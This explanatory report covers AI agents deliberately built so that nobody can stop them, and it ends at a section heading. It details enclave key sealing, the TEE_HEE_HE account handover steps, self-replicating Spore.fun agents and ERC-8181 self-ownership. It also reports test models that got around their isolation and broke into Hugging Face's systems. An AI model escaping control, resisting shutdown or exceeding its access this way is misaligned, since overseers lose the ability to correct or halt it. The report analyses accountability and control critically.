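# AI agents that nobody can stop: irrevocable agents, accountability and control

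## What is an irrevocable agent, and what does it run on?

An irrevocable agent is an AI agent that its makers have set up so that no single party, themselves included, can stop it, change it or take back its funds and accounts. Most AI agents, by contrast, run on servers that a company owns or rents and spend from an account in somebody's name, and when one misbehaves the company kills the process or cancels its passwords. Somebody therefore holds override power, meaning the practical ability to halt the agent, alter it or move its assets against its programming. In *Sovereign Agents*, a paper on AI agents that run on decentralised networks, Hu and Rong (2026) ask who "can decisively intervene when something must stop, change, or be ended", and the makers of an irrevocable agent intend that nobody can.

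Developers have been deploying agents like this since about 2024. They had to invent little, because nearly all the parts already existed for other purposes.

### The parts

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human intervention between steps. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes how an agent takes in messages and documents, plans, keeps a memory, calls outside tools such as a payment service, and sometimes hands work to other agents. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and running it is called inference. Many agents send their questions to a company that runs the model, and pay for each answer, instead of holding the weights themselves.

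A blockchain is a public record that many independent computers keep in sync. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic consortium IC3, compares it to a bulletin board where people can add messages but nobody can remove them. Money on a blockchain is held in an account, and moving it requires a digital signature made with that account's private key, a long secret number. A cryptographic wallet is the software or device that holds the key. Any person or program that has the key can spend the money.

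A blockchain can also hold programs, called smart contracts, which every computer in the network runs in the same way. Once a smart contract is deployed, nobody can change or stop it, not even its deployer, unless its code allows it. In at least one notable exception, the Ethereum network stopped a contract called The DAO in 2016. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) points out that this took a contested change to the rules of the entire network.

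Everyday spending by an agent works best with money that has a steady price. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer pegs to an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar, and backs with reserves. The main stablecoins are Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT. Ether, the native currency of Ethereum, has no issuer and its price floats. Having an issuer matters for control because a company that issues a token can also freeze it.

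A blockchain can hold an agent's money, but it is a poor place to run the agent. Its contents are public, so it cannot by itself keep a private key secret, and every validating computer repeats every computation, which makes running a large model there too expensive. The agent therefore has to run on an ordinary machine, whose owner could normally read its memory, copy the key and empty the wallet. The usual way to prevent this is to run the agent in an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Intel and AMD build this feature into server processors, and NVIDIA now offers it on the graphics chips that run AI models.

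Remote attestation lets a distant party check what code is running inside the enclave. The hardware signs a statement identifying the code, and the distant party checks the signature against certificates from the chip maker. Forough and colleagues stress that this is what makes enclaves useful between strangers, because a verifier can withhold secrets until it has confirmed that the right code is running on a machine in the right condition. A key-release service hands over an agent's secret keys only after checking the attestation. If someone loads an altered version of the program, the attestation no longer matches and that version gets no keys, even if the person who loaded it wrote the agent.

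The last part is the machine itself. Its owner, or whoever rents it out, is the agent's host. An agent can run in a conventional data centre or on a decentralised compute market such as Akash or io.net. In these markets, independent owners rent out their hardware, and smart contracts match jobs to machines and pay the owners in tokens. A program with a wallet can in principle rent computing power there without a bank account or a legal name.

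Enclaves and blockchains have complementary strengths. An enclave keeps data secret and protects a program from tampering, but it can't keep the machine powered on. A blockchain stays up even when some of the participants are hostile, but it doesn't keep data secret. An agent that stores its keys in an enclave and its money on a blockchain gets much of both protections, though its program still stops when the machine running it does.

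### Two meanings of autonomy

A wallet does not make an AI agent autonomous, Allen and colleagues argue in their survey, although companies that sell wallets for agents often advertise that it does, and that the agent can then earn, spend and survive by itself. They attribute this misconception partly to two research communities using the word "autonomous" differently. In AI, an autonomous system acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, which they call intelligence autonomy. Blockchain researchers call a smart contract autonomous because it withstands tampering, censorship and shutdown, which they call execution autonomy.

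A wallet lets an agent pay and trade without a person approving each step, though conventional financial services with a programming interface can offer the same automation. It doesn't make the model more intelligent, and an administrator can still switch off the server the model runs on.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as one that holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and other agents. The definition excludes trading tools that wait for a human to confirm, bots that follow fixed rules, and chatbots that only give advice. It doesn't address shutdown, so an agent can meet every condition even if someone can shut it down at any moment.

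Hu and Rong call the same two properties autonomy and sovereignty. They deliberately define sovereignty narrowly, to mean that in practice nobody can unilaterally end the agent's operation. The term doesn't imply that the agent rules anybody or has a right to exist. An agent can have either property without the other. An agent on a company's cloud may plan its own work for weeks but stop running when the company closes the account, while a crude program that follows rigid rules may be very hard to stop because of where it runs. An irrevocable agent has a good measure of both properties, and its sovereignty distinguishes it from the many AI agents already in use.

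### Six layers, and how hard each one is

An agent may be hard to shut down because of the infrastructure it runs on. Hu and Rong divide this infrastructure into six layers, from the cables up.

| Layer | What it consists of | Why it resists intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Cables, data centres, wireless networks | Many redundant routes, although each owner is subject to some national law |
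| Internet protocols | The rules for routing traffic | Traffic can take another path when one closes |
| Blockchain | The shared record and its smart contracts | A change needs agreement among a large majority of validators |
| Decentralised compute | Markets that match jobs to machines | Many independent owners, with contracts doing the coordination |
| Enclave | Protected hardware on one machine | The host cannot inspect or alter what runs inside |
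| Agent | Model weights, program logic, memory, private keys | The keys exist only inside the protected area |

They use "infrastructural hardness" to describe a spectrum of how strongly all this resists intervention or collapse. A system at the soft end has an identifiable operator whom a court can compel. At the hard end, nobody can override the system, not even its original developers. Six properties move an agent towards the hard end: execution spread over many machines, exclusive control of its own keys, rules that change only by collective agreement, enough money to survive losing any one supplier, code that nobody can edit after deployment, and earlier choices that are hard to undo.

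On this account hardness belongs to an agent's situation. Hu and Rong make the point with a single agent in two places: with its keys in an enclave and its dealings on a major blockchain it is hard to override, and on a centralised cloud it is soft however sophisticated the model. Anything that changes the infrastructure therefore changes what is possible for every agent on it. (The same layering spreads responsibility thin, since each supplier can point to another.)

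Hu and Rong write that an agent inherits protection from every layer and is also vulnerable to failure at any of them, but they give no rule for combining the two. The vulnerability may well matter more. If an agent needs all six layers to work, a hard blockchain does not make up for a soft host, and the agent is about as hard as its softest layer. They do allow that hardness can be partial. For example, an agent may have untouchable funds and a social media account that the platform can quickly suspend.

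Money adds a complication, because an agent that cannot pay its bills stops without anyone's intervention. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study agents that sustain their own operation without continuing human involvement, and sort them into four levels. At Level 1 a human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by withdrawing its credentials. A Level 2 agent holds its own funds and at least breaks even, which Qu and colleagues write as

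E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and the costs are those of inference, outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. Such an agent still depends on one host or one account, so shutting that down disables it whatever its balance. At Level 3 it can copy itself to new machines, and the line of copies survives as long as new ones start up faster than others can take them down. Level 4 adds the ability to rewrite its own tools and strategies as conditions change.

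An agent can be self-sovereign, irrevocable, or both. Qu and colleagues describe agents whose copies all draw on a wallet shared with the developer. Those agents could cover their own costs for years, but the developer could still stop them by withdrawing the money. An agent with sealed keys and a shrinking balance is irrevocable but not self-sovereign, since nobody can recall it but it will run out of money on a predictable date.

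### Four ways to have no operator

Two roles matter when an agent does harm. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can stop it in practice. The accountable principal is an identified person or company that is legally responsible for what the agent does, whether or not it runs the agent. With ordinary software, one company usually fills both roles, so nobody needs to distinguish them. An agent can lack an accountable operator for four different reasons.

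An agent's operator may be unknown. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI announced five days later that the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An unknown operator may therefore turn out to be an ordinary company that has lawyers and can shut the agent down.

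Sometimes people know who the operator is, and the operator could in principle stop the agent, but nobody can compel them to. For example, the operator may live in a country that will not enforce a foreign judgment.

The third case is peculiar to irrevocable agents. The person who launched the agent is known and can be brought to court, but has no power to override it and so, strictly speaking, is no longer its operator. Hu and Rong note that regulators might identify and punish the people who deployed a rogue agent and still be unable to halt it. This case can overlap with anonymity. If an unknown deployer also kept no keys, finding them would give regulators someone to prosecute or sue but no way to stop the agent.

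Finally, the operator may no longer exist. Hu and Fangting write about agents whose owners die, lose their keys, or belong to a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that governs itself by token votes through smart contracts) whose members have drifted away. The blockchain does not record when this happens, and the program keeps running and paying from its wallet with nobody watching for errors or correcting them. Hu and Fangting call such agents feralised, after domestic animals gone wild, and observe that they never exactly die, because an agent that stops when its wallet is empty starts again when anyone adds money. That fits a program on a blockchain better than one in an enclave, which somebody would also have to restart on a working machine. Their paper is openly speculative and built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035. It makes a plausible case that the problem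 could arise but does not show how often it does. An owner who has lost the keys is still alive and can be sued, so that example belongs with the deployers who have no override power.

### Release and escape

All four situations can arise because somebody decided to let an agent go. In an escape, by contrast, a system gets out of its operator's control, although the operator meant to keep it.

The break-in at Hugging Face was a partial loss of control of this second sort. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls isolating them from the internet, entered another company's systems and took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could still stop the test runs, and it later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It could do both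 because the weights had never left its own computers. The newsletter Hyperdimensional makes the same distinction, calling the agents rogue but not truly sovereign. They had not copied their weights or tried to obtain other computing power, and as a last resort somebody could have unplugged the machines.

OpenAI lost control of what its agents did but kept the power to override them. The makers of an irrevocable agent lack that power from the first day, though the agent may for years do exactly what they hoped. Better test environments and closer monitoring help prevent escapes, but they do very little to stop someone who wants to let an agent loose. Hyperdimensional gives a first-hand account of meeting several such people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents as performance art or because they are convinced that computation can never be unsafe.

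### An example agent

Arguments about agents like these depend on details such as how much money there is, who holds it, and which supplier could refuse service. A deliberately simple hypothetical agent provides some.

The example agent runs in one enclave on one rented machine. A key-release service checks the agent's attestation before giving it its keys, and the deployer kept no copy of them. The agent owns $200,000 in a stablecoin and $50,000 in ether. It costs $100 a day to run, including inference bought from a commercial provider. The enclave therefore holds the agent's program, memory and keys, but the model's weights are on someone else's servers. The agent finds customers through its one social media account.

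At some point the agent begins selling a worthless token, and buyers lose $2,000 a day, or $80,000 over 40 days. In that time the agent spends $4,000 on its own upkeep, which is 1.6 per cent of what it owns. With no income at all, its $250,000 would last 2,500 days, nearly seven years, if the price of ether held steady. The stablecoin alone would last 2,000 days, so waiting for the agent to run out of money is not a practical way to stop it. If a twentieth of the buyers' losses reached its wallet, it would cover its costs indefinitely.

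By Qu and colleagues' classification, that income would make it a Level 2 agent, which funds itself but is tied to a single host. It is harder to place on Hu and Rong's spectrum. It scores well on custody of its keys, on money, and on code that nobody can change without forfeiting the keys. It scores about as badly as an agent can on the spread of its execution, because it runs on one machine and has no copies. It also depends on a host, an inference provider, a key-release service, a chip maker, a stablecoin issuer and a social media platform. Each is a possible chokepoint, a party or service the agent depends on that can cut it off. Its deployer has no more power over it than the people who bought the token.

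## How have agents been given sole control of their accounts?

On 29 October 2024, a small group of developers gave an AI agent an account on X (formerly Twitter) and locked themselves out of it. The agent, TEE_HEE_HE, posted short messages and could send and receive ether. Its makers came from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport, a project linked to the Ethereum developers Flashbots. Their published step-by-step description shows fairly exactly what they gave up and what they kept.

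Nous Research presented the experiment as a way to prove that an AI was running its own account. Several accounts on X already claimed to belong to an AI, including Truth Terminal, one of the best known. But an operator had to paste Truth Terminal's words into X or at least look after its passwords, and its creator also had the key to its wallet. Observers could not tell whether a given post came from the AI or from a person. The makers of TEE_HEE_HE arranged never to know its password, because even an honest operator who had known it could not prove that they had forgotten it.

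### The handover

The wallet was the easy part. The program generated a private key inside the enclave and never sent it out. An X account is harder to hand over, because somebody has to set it up and that person knows the password. There are also several ways back into an account without the password. The program closed them in this order:

1. The developers gave it the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that no such option was set, generated a new password inside the enclave and replaced the old one.
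2. It logged in to X through an automated browser and changed that password too. It then linked the X account to the email address it had just taken over, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It asked X for an access token, a credential that lets software read and post without a browser, and approved the request itself.
4. From then on it posted through the token, at first every 30 minutes.

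The email account comes first because whoever controls it can reset the X password. Each removal in the second step eliminates another way to use the account. A phone number would also allow a password reset, a connected app might still have permission to post, and a browser already logged in would need no password.

Immediately after the password change, the program obtained an attestation, a signed statement with one part that an application can fill in. The program put the name of the X account there. The published code obtains the attestation only after taking over the account, so a valid one containing that name is evidence that the handover took place.

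Anyone could in theory check all this, but it took some work. Phala's *TEE Meme Coin Community*, a walkthrough by the company behind the enclave software, explains that the attestation covered a file naming the program to run. The file also contained secret access keys for outside services, so the makers could not publish it. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show without revealing the file that it named the published program. Phala also admitted that outsiders could not yet rebuild the underlying operating system exactly from its source code and had to inspect the finished image instead.

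TEE_HEE_HE's makers disclosed the powers they kept. The agent ran on one machine, and they wrote that they could "simply pull the power plug". Seven days after launch, the program would also print the account's credentials to a log so that they could recover the account or pass it to another AI. Such a timed release is one way to build an agent that people can eventually take back. TEE_HEE_HE was therefore never fully irrevocable, although its makers could not post as the agent during the first week.

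The enclave contained the agent's memory, its accounts and the program that ran it, but not the language model. The agent sent its queries to OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to models run by other companies, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to do so faithfully. If someone there had swapped the model or edited its answers, the agent would have posted different things while its attestation stayed valid. Whoever paid for the access keys could presumably also have cancelled them.

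### Did humans kill it within a day?

*Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, an essay by Dead Chain(aka Ethereum) Anonymous User that promotes a rival agent and its token, claims that the supposedly autonomous AI "was killed in one day by human". In fact, someone reported the account and X suspended it, which blocked access for six days.

The six days may not be the observed length of the suspension. The essay includes an attestation for the rival agent with a certificate dated 3 November 2024, five days after TEE_HEE_HE's launch. If the essay went up at about that time, the account could hardly have been suspended for six days. The author was probably counting the days until the makers could get the password back, since one day of posting and six days of waiting add up to the seven-day lock. Neither X nor the makers are known to have confirmed the suspension. The author also had a grievance, having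 watched the makers dismiss a token called $TEE as a scam.

The most plausible explanation is still that X suspended the account after a complaint, roughly a day after launch. A suspension would not have affected the enclave, the program or the wallet, and X can reverse it, so it would be wrong to say the agent was killed. But the handover would have made the suspension harder to resolve, because the makers could not log in until the seventh day, and the author points out that any rescue by humans would have spoiled the experiment. It remains unclear whether they recovered the account that day, and when they finally switched the machine off.

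Most of the money associated with TEE_HEE_HE never belonged to the agent. According to Phala's timeline, somebody created the $TEE memecoin, a token that people trade because of a joke or a trend, on Ethereum 34 minutes after the makers announced the agent. Its market value approached $50 million within six hours and then fell to $20 million, according to Deep Tide TechFlow's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024). By April 2026, DEXrabbit's *TEE (Tee_Hee_He) Token on Ethereum* listed it at about $67,730, more than 99.8 per cent below the peak.

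Phala wrote that the attestation made it easy to verify that the agent had no link with the token, but this is only partly true. Anyone who reads the attested code can see that the program does not mint tokens, but no attestation can show who owns an outside wallet. Deep Tide TechFlow relayed a trader's finding that the first address to send the agent money had bought $TEE very early. This does not prove wrongdoing by the makers, though the enclave's attestation could not rule it out.

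The anonymous author's own agent, Brick, was an attempt to avoid depending on X. It wrote its messages directly onto the Ethereum blockchain, and a separate program copied them to Telegram and X, so a suspension would remove only a copy. A 2 per cent levy on purchases and sales of its token paid its transaction fees. The author promised to stay anonymous and do nothing further after launch, but said that an empty wallet, a failure of Ethereum or a shutdown of its virtual machine could still silence Brick. The virtual machine ran on Amazon's cloud, so Brick still depended on a large American company, and whoever held the Amazon account could presumably close it.

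### Spore.fun: agents that had to earn their keep

TEE_HEE_HE had an account and a wallet but did not run a business. Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and others at Phala launched on 25 December 2024, gave its agents a reason to make money. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed Spore.fun for four months, collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent, tracing transactions and interviewing two core developers.

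Each agent started by issuing its own memecoin on the Solana blockchain and advertising it on X. It used the money from the token to pay for computing in Phala's network of enclaves. If the token's fully diluted valuation (its price multiplied by all the tokens that could exist) reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The program copied the agent's settings, changed some of them at random and started one or more new agents with their own wallets. An agent that missed the target within a set period, for example 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself. According to Hu and Rong, its remaining money then went to a common treasury, but according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), it went to the agent's parent.

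The second generation had two agents, the third had six, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By May 2025 all thirteen were gone. Only the original agent remained, with $114,072 in its wallet and a token valued at $1.1 million.

The developers intervened in the first few months, although the publicity promised that humans would stay out and Phala still describes the agents as evolving "without human intervention". Traders known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up the tokens as soon as they appeared, leaving none for other buyers. The developers responded with a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. When legitimate buyers complained, the developers wrote another patch, which tested launches at random and published the token's address only once the buying looked natural. Hu and Rong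 call these interventions crucial to the survival of later generations.

People could influence the agents in other ways. Token holders voted on what the next generation should be like. Trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, an agent would store it in memory and start using it. X could limit or suspend the accounts, and it required a verified phone number from anyone using its developer tools.

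Hu and Rong give contradictory accounts of whether Spore.fun's developers could stop an agent. In the case study, they report that the developers had a "kill switch" that could terminate any agent at will. In *Sovereign Agents*, a year later, they write that even the original developers could not terminate the agents or get at their private keys, and call Spore.fun "a near-maximally sovereign configuration". The earlier account is more credible because it rests on interviews with the people who built the system, while the later one is a short illustration with no new evidence. The developers may well have been able to stop the programs without having access to the keys, since an enclave cannot keep its own machine running.

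It is unclear how much of Spore.fun still runs. The Grid's directory entry, *Spore*, listed the project as active in July 2026, but the entry describes the platform and doesn't show whether any particular agent is still running. Hu and Fangting still used Spore.fun as their real-world example in August 2026, relying on the 2025 observations.

### Truth Terminal and Freysa

The two other agents that often come up in this discussion had less independence, or had it only within a narrow task.

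Truth Terminal began as performance art by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey. It asked for money on X and obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A memecoin associated with it, $GOAT, reached a peak valuation of $1 billion. Hu and Rong wrote in their case study that the agent had issued the token itself, but their later paper attributes it to supporters. If supporters launched the token, its success is not evidence that an agent can run a business. The valuation also does not represent money the agent held.

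Ayrey had the agent's X account and wallet key, so he could intervene at every point. He could have posted in the agent's name or moved its money, and outsiders could not have detected it. Nous Research complained that nobody could check, but did not accuse him of doing either. X could also have suspended the account. None of these sources gives a date on which Truth Terminal stopped.

Freysa was a game in which people tried to talk an AI agent into releasing a prize fund. Hu and Rong treat the agent as sovereign within a narrow field, because humans could reverse its decisions about the money only by persuading it. But an agent can have sole authority over payments while someone else controls the server it runs on, and Hu and Rong do not discuss whether the organisers could have switched the agent off or replaced it between rounds. Persuasion is also a kind of override, and it was open to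 any member of the public who could convince the agent.

### An agent that owns its own token

Each of these projects invented its own arrangements. In December 2025, Kieran Cyan and Michael Alan Ruderman of Cyan Society proposed ERC-8181, a common arrangement for Ethereum. *The Agent That Owns Itself* (Antoine, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells blockchain monitoring tools, explains the proposal.

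ERC-8181 builds on non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique tokens that normally record who owns something. An earlier standard lets an NFT have its own wallet, controlled by whoever owns the NFT. If an agent's identity and money are attached to such a token, its owner can sell or take the whole agent by transferring the NFT. ERC-8181 prevents this by transferring the NFT into its own wallet. The wallet then owns the NFT that controls it, and no human owns either.

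A loop like that can't act by itself, so the proposal adds executors, which are addresses with permission to act for the agent. An executor may be a program in an enclave, another smart contract, or a key that a network of computers holds jointly. The proposal defines six separate permissions, including making calls to other contracts, transferring assets, and appointing or removing other executors. The deployer has to name an executor before moving the NFT into the wallet, or nobody can ever operate the wallet and its contents stay locked.

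In practice the executors control the account, so the absence of an owner is only weak evidence that the agent has sole control. Antoine recommends checking the public history of appointments, because anyone who has ever had the power to manage executors may still have access. This check will find a human's address in the history, but it won't reveal that a contract listed there is controlled by a human, or that the program in an enclave accepts instructions from its author.

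For recovery, the proposal has the executor regularly submit proof that the agent is still running. If the proofs stop for longer than a set time, a nominee chosen in advance can take over. The mechanism Antoine describes would not stop an agent that misbehaves while its proofs keep arriving on time, although he presents it as the answer to an agent that "goes rogue" and burns through its tokens. The example agent could sell its worthless token every day for years as long as the proofs continued.

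ERC-8181 was still a proposal when Antoine wrote in April 2026. The proposal's own demonstration, run on a test network in December 2025, showed that an agent could call itself through its own wallet. The executor in that deployment had permission only to record fingerprints of the agent's state, so it could not spend or transfer anything.

### Agents launched in 2026

By 2026 companies were selling the components for such agents as a standard service. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* lists 22 projects that run on its enclave platform. Sovra, a cartoonist that criticises large technology companies, is the closest to a self-funding agent. EigenCloud states that it "earns for its survival" and improves itself with help from human and AI contributors, but gives no figures for Sovra's income or costs and does not say who can shut it down. Most of the others are ordinary services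 in which the enclave protects the customer's privacy, such as tools for filling in tax forms and negotiating salaries. These services may well hold secrets that their operators cannot read, but nothing in the descriptions suggests that the operators have given up the ability to turn them off.

Other owners hand their agents money. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer pashpashpash describes giving an agent a wallet containing $50,000, an X account and access keys for several services, after weeks of withholding them. The developer reports that neither a software exploit nor a malicious instruction caused the $450,000 loss. An owner who gives an agent credentials can still use them. TEE_HEE_HE's makers took the separate, deliberate step of replacing every password they had known, but pashpashpash does not describe doing this.

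Humans usually still hold the owner keys to an agent's account. Hu and Fangting describe a typical money-making agent of 2026 as having a human principal who holds these keys, sets the agent's objective and collects the profit.

### Who could intervene

Dividing override power into four parts makes it easier to compare, because a person may have one part without the others.

| Agent | Stop the process | Move the funds | Close the account | Change the code |
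|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE_HEE_HE | Its makers, by cutting the power | Only the program | X at any time; its makers after seven days | Nobody while it ran, though the model was outside the enclave |
| Brick | Amazon, and presumably the deployer | Only the program | Nobody on the blockchain; X and Telegram could remove copies | Nobody while it ran |
| Spore.fun agents | The developers, according to the 2025 interviews | Only the program, under fixed rules | X | The developers, at least for new generations |
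| Truth Terminal | Its creator | Its creator | X or its creator | Its creator |
| Freysa | Unclear | The agent, if someone persuaded it | Not relevant to the game | Unclear |
| An ERC-8181 agent | Whoever runs its executor | An executor with permission | Depends on the platform | Depends on the executor |

The entries for TEE_HEE_HE and Brick assume that the enclave worked as intended. If it did, the evidence supports the claim that for seven days TEE_HEE_HE's makers could not post as the agent, spend its ether or change its program. They could also show this to strangers, which Ayrey could not have done for Truth Terminal, however scrupulously he behaved.

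The claim that nobody could stop these agents has no comparable support. The makers of TEE_HEE_HE said outright that they could stop it, and Brick's author named a shutdown of the machine as one of its weaknesses. Hu and Rong make the claim most strongly, about Spore.fun, but their own earlier interviews are evidence against it. ERC-8181 doesn't support the claim either, because it specifies who may sign for an agent but not where the agent runs.

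The example agent goes further than TEE_HEE_HE, since it has no release date and its deployer will never see the keys. It also runs on a rented machine, so the power to shut it down, which Nous Research had over TEE_HEE_HE, belongs to a stranger who may not know what the machine is running.

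## Why would anyone give up the power to stop an agent?

Builders most often say that people will trust an agent more if its maker cannot interfere with it. Someone who can stop an agent can usually also rewrite it, post in its name or take its money, and outsiders cannot check that this never happens. Some builders also want privacy, profit or protection from platforms that might cut the agent off, and some simply want to see what happens. Few of these aims require a maker to give up every power to override the agent.

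### Proof that no human is writing the posts

Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, written by the makers of TEE_HEE_HE, calls the difficulty of telling an AI's posts from its maker's the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player inside. It compares following an account that a human can still control to watching a tightrope walker who wears a safety rope. Even if the walker never leans on the rope, the audience wanted to see someone cross without one.

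They also describe their project as deepfake prevention in reverse. Developers watermark language models' output so that it can't pass for human work, whereas here a human might pass for an AI. People can lose money through this deception if they buy a token because they believe an AI is acting alone.

This is a good argument for sealing the password, but a poor one for making an agent unstoppable. To show that no human wrote the posts, the makers had to lose the ability to post as the agent and to alter its program. They could still pull the plug, and that didn't weaken their proof, because switching an agent off doesn't change what it has written. (A maker could in theory censor an agent by switching it off at awkward moments, but followers would notice the gaps.)

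### A promise about money

Phala's *truth of AI Agent* calls an agent in an enclave "unruggable", after the "rug pull", in which the people behind a crypto project collect money from the public and disappear with it. Oasis, which like Phala promotes enclaves, warns in *The Agentic Web* that ordinary servers leave an agent's passwords and private keys within its creator's reach, so anyone dealing with the agent has to trust the creator not to misuse them.

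Economists call it a credible commitment when someone makes a promise believable by giving up the ability to break it. Suppose the example agent invests other people's money, and somebody is thinking of depositing $1,000 for a year. There are two versions of the agent. In one, the deployer has kept a key that can halt the agent, repair it and move its funds. The other is the agent as first described, which nobody can repair. Let

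- p be the chance that a deployer with the key steals the deposit during the year,
- q be the chance that the agent fails in a way that will lose the deposit unless somebody steps in, and
- s be the chance that a deployer with the key steps in successfully.

Assume that theft and failure are independent, that each costs the whole deposit, and that the two versions otherwise earn the same. The chance of losing the money is then

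with the key: p + (1 − p) × q × (1 − s)

without the key: q

If repair always works, s is 1 and the depositor only has to compare p with q. With a 5 per cent chance of theft, the expected loss with the key is $50. Without the key, it is $20 if the agent has a 2 per cent chance of failing and $100 if that chance is 10 per cent. For any value of s, the version without the key has the lower expected loss when q is below p / (p + s − ps).

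| Chance of theft by a deployer with the key | Break-even chance of failure if repair always works | Break-even chance of failure if repair works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 33.3% |

If the agent's chance of failing is below the break-even figure, the depositor should prefer the version that nobody can repair. Depositors therefore have the most reason to choose that version when the deployer is anonymous and has no reputation to lose, and the least reason when the deployer is an established company they can sue.

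The deployer can also gain from the commitment. A depositor who faces a 5 per cent chance of theft needs about 5.3 per cent more back from a successful investment to break even. A deployer who removes that risk can attract deposits on better terms, provided the agent is reliable.

Attestation helps a depositor with only half of this comparison. It can show that the program gives its deployer no way to withdraw the money, which brings p close to zero. It doesn't help estimate q, because nobody can tell from the code how often a language model will make a ruinous decision. A larger fund increases both risks, since it gives a deployer who has a key more reason to take the money and outsiders more reason to try to trick the agent into paying them.

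The depositor's calculation also leaves out the harm to other people. The buyers who lose $2,000 a day to the example agent's worthless token deposited nothing and had no say in whether the deployer kept a key. They would be better off if somebody could stop the agent, even if its deployer were dishonest towards depositors.

A key that could halt the agent but not move its funds would remove most of the risk of theft. The deployer might still hold the deposits to ransom by refusing to restart the program, but could not take them. The commitment argument therefore supports giving up power over the money much more strongly than giving up the power to stop the agent.

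### What builders told interviewers

For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong asked people who had deployed such agents why they did it. The first version of the study drew on eight interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each and eight recordings of talks and panels at a 2025 Ethereum summit.

The eight interviewees included two developers at decentralised cloud companies, the founder of a network that pools privately owned hardware, and a developer at an organisation that researches blockchain risks. The others were a game developer, a manager at a decentralised finance company, the creator of a blockchain social app and an academic. The summit speakers included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Shaw Walters, a co-founder of ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for building these agents.

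The team used thematic analysis, which sorts interview material by recurring ideas. One researcher drafted labels from the study's questions and three transcripts, revised them with colleagues, and then labelled the remaining transcripts while the others reviewed the work. The team grouped similar labels into themes. This method can show what kinds of reasons builders have, but not how common each reason is.

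Participants disagreed about what they were building. Several described agents that no human could edit after launch. The finance manager objected that the models, the logic connecting them and the platforms where they operate are mostly centralised, so the agent isn't really decentralised.

Trust was the main motive, though participants placed it in different things:

- One trusted machines more than people: "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do".
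- Another explained that traders feel safer when the agent has the private keys, because no human can suddenly sell off its tokens.
- A developer argued that depositors need proof that nobody has built in a back door or hijacked the agent, and that only an enclave can provide it.
- Others distrusted any arrangement in which a single organisation can change the rules.

A revised version from September 2025 adds public visibility as a source of trust. When an agent manages a shared budget on a blockchain, anyone can check whether it paid out what the members agreed to, and builders hope this will reduce bribery and insider dealing.

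The belief that AI doesn't trick people is the weakest of these reasons, since Hu and colleagues themselves list deception among the known faults of language models. People can also trust an agent to be free of human control when it isn't. Hu and colleagues write that supporters trust such agents because no human operator can manipulate them, and they give Truth Terminal as a leading example. But its creator had both its X account and its wallet key. He also considered putting its assets into a charitable trust with a board to guide it, which would have added human supervision.

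Participants also had serious doubts. One compared deploying such an agent to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Others observed that an agent cannot feel a penalty, so the threat of punishment does not deter it. The creator of the social app reported that agents had posted material that broke the community's norms, and that nobody could delete it. Many builders had not foreseen these problems before launch.

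One developer's team had not issued the token linked to its agent, but the team controlled whether the agent kept running, so the developer concluded that "legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". Anyone who believes that control brings responsibility also has a less admirable reason to give up control, which is to avoid responsibility for what the agent does.

Hu and colleagues call the central difficulty a "trustless-versus-trustworthy" paradox. In blockchain jargon, a system is trustless if its users don't have to trust any particular person or company. Sealing an agent in an enclave removes the need to trust its operator, but users must then trust a language model that makes mistakes, invents facts and may act on false information that strangers have planted. The enclave also prevents honest people from repairing the agent. A kill switch would let them intervene, but Hu and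 colleagues argue that it would also restore the human control that builders wanted to eliminate.

That last step does not hold for every switch, because much depends on who can use it and when. A developer of Spore.fun described a switch that followed a fixed rule, under which the server stopped running any agent whose market value fell for two weeks. Other participants wanted human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a group that could jointly freeze an agent. The Spore.fun developer also said that his company's key system lets one key holder, several holders together or a vote of token holders approve updates. So several people who praised freedom from human control had kept some control or wanted to. A depositor might reasonably accept a switch that several independent people must agree to use, but not trust one that the maker can use alone.

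Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that they found many participants through referrals, which tends to bring in people with similar backgrounds. They interviewed mainly developers and industry pioneers, and left other groups to later work. At least three of the eight interviewees worked for companies that supply the infrastructure, so they had a commercial interest in recommending it. The study is good evidence of how builders justify these agents, but it does little to show that the public wants them.

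### Independence from platforms, and privacy

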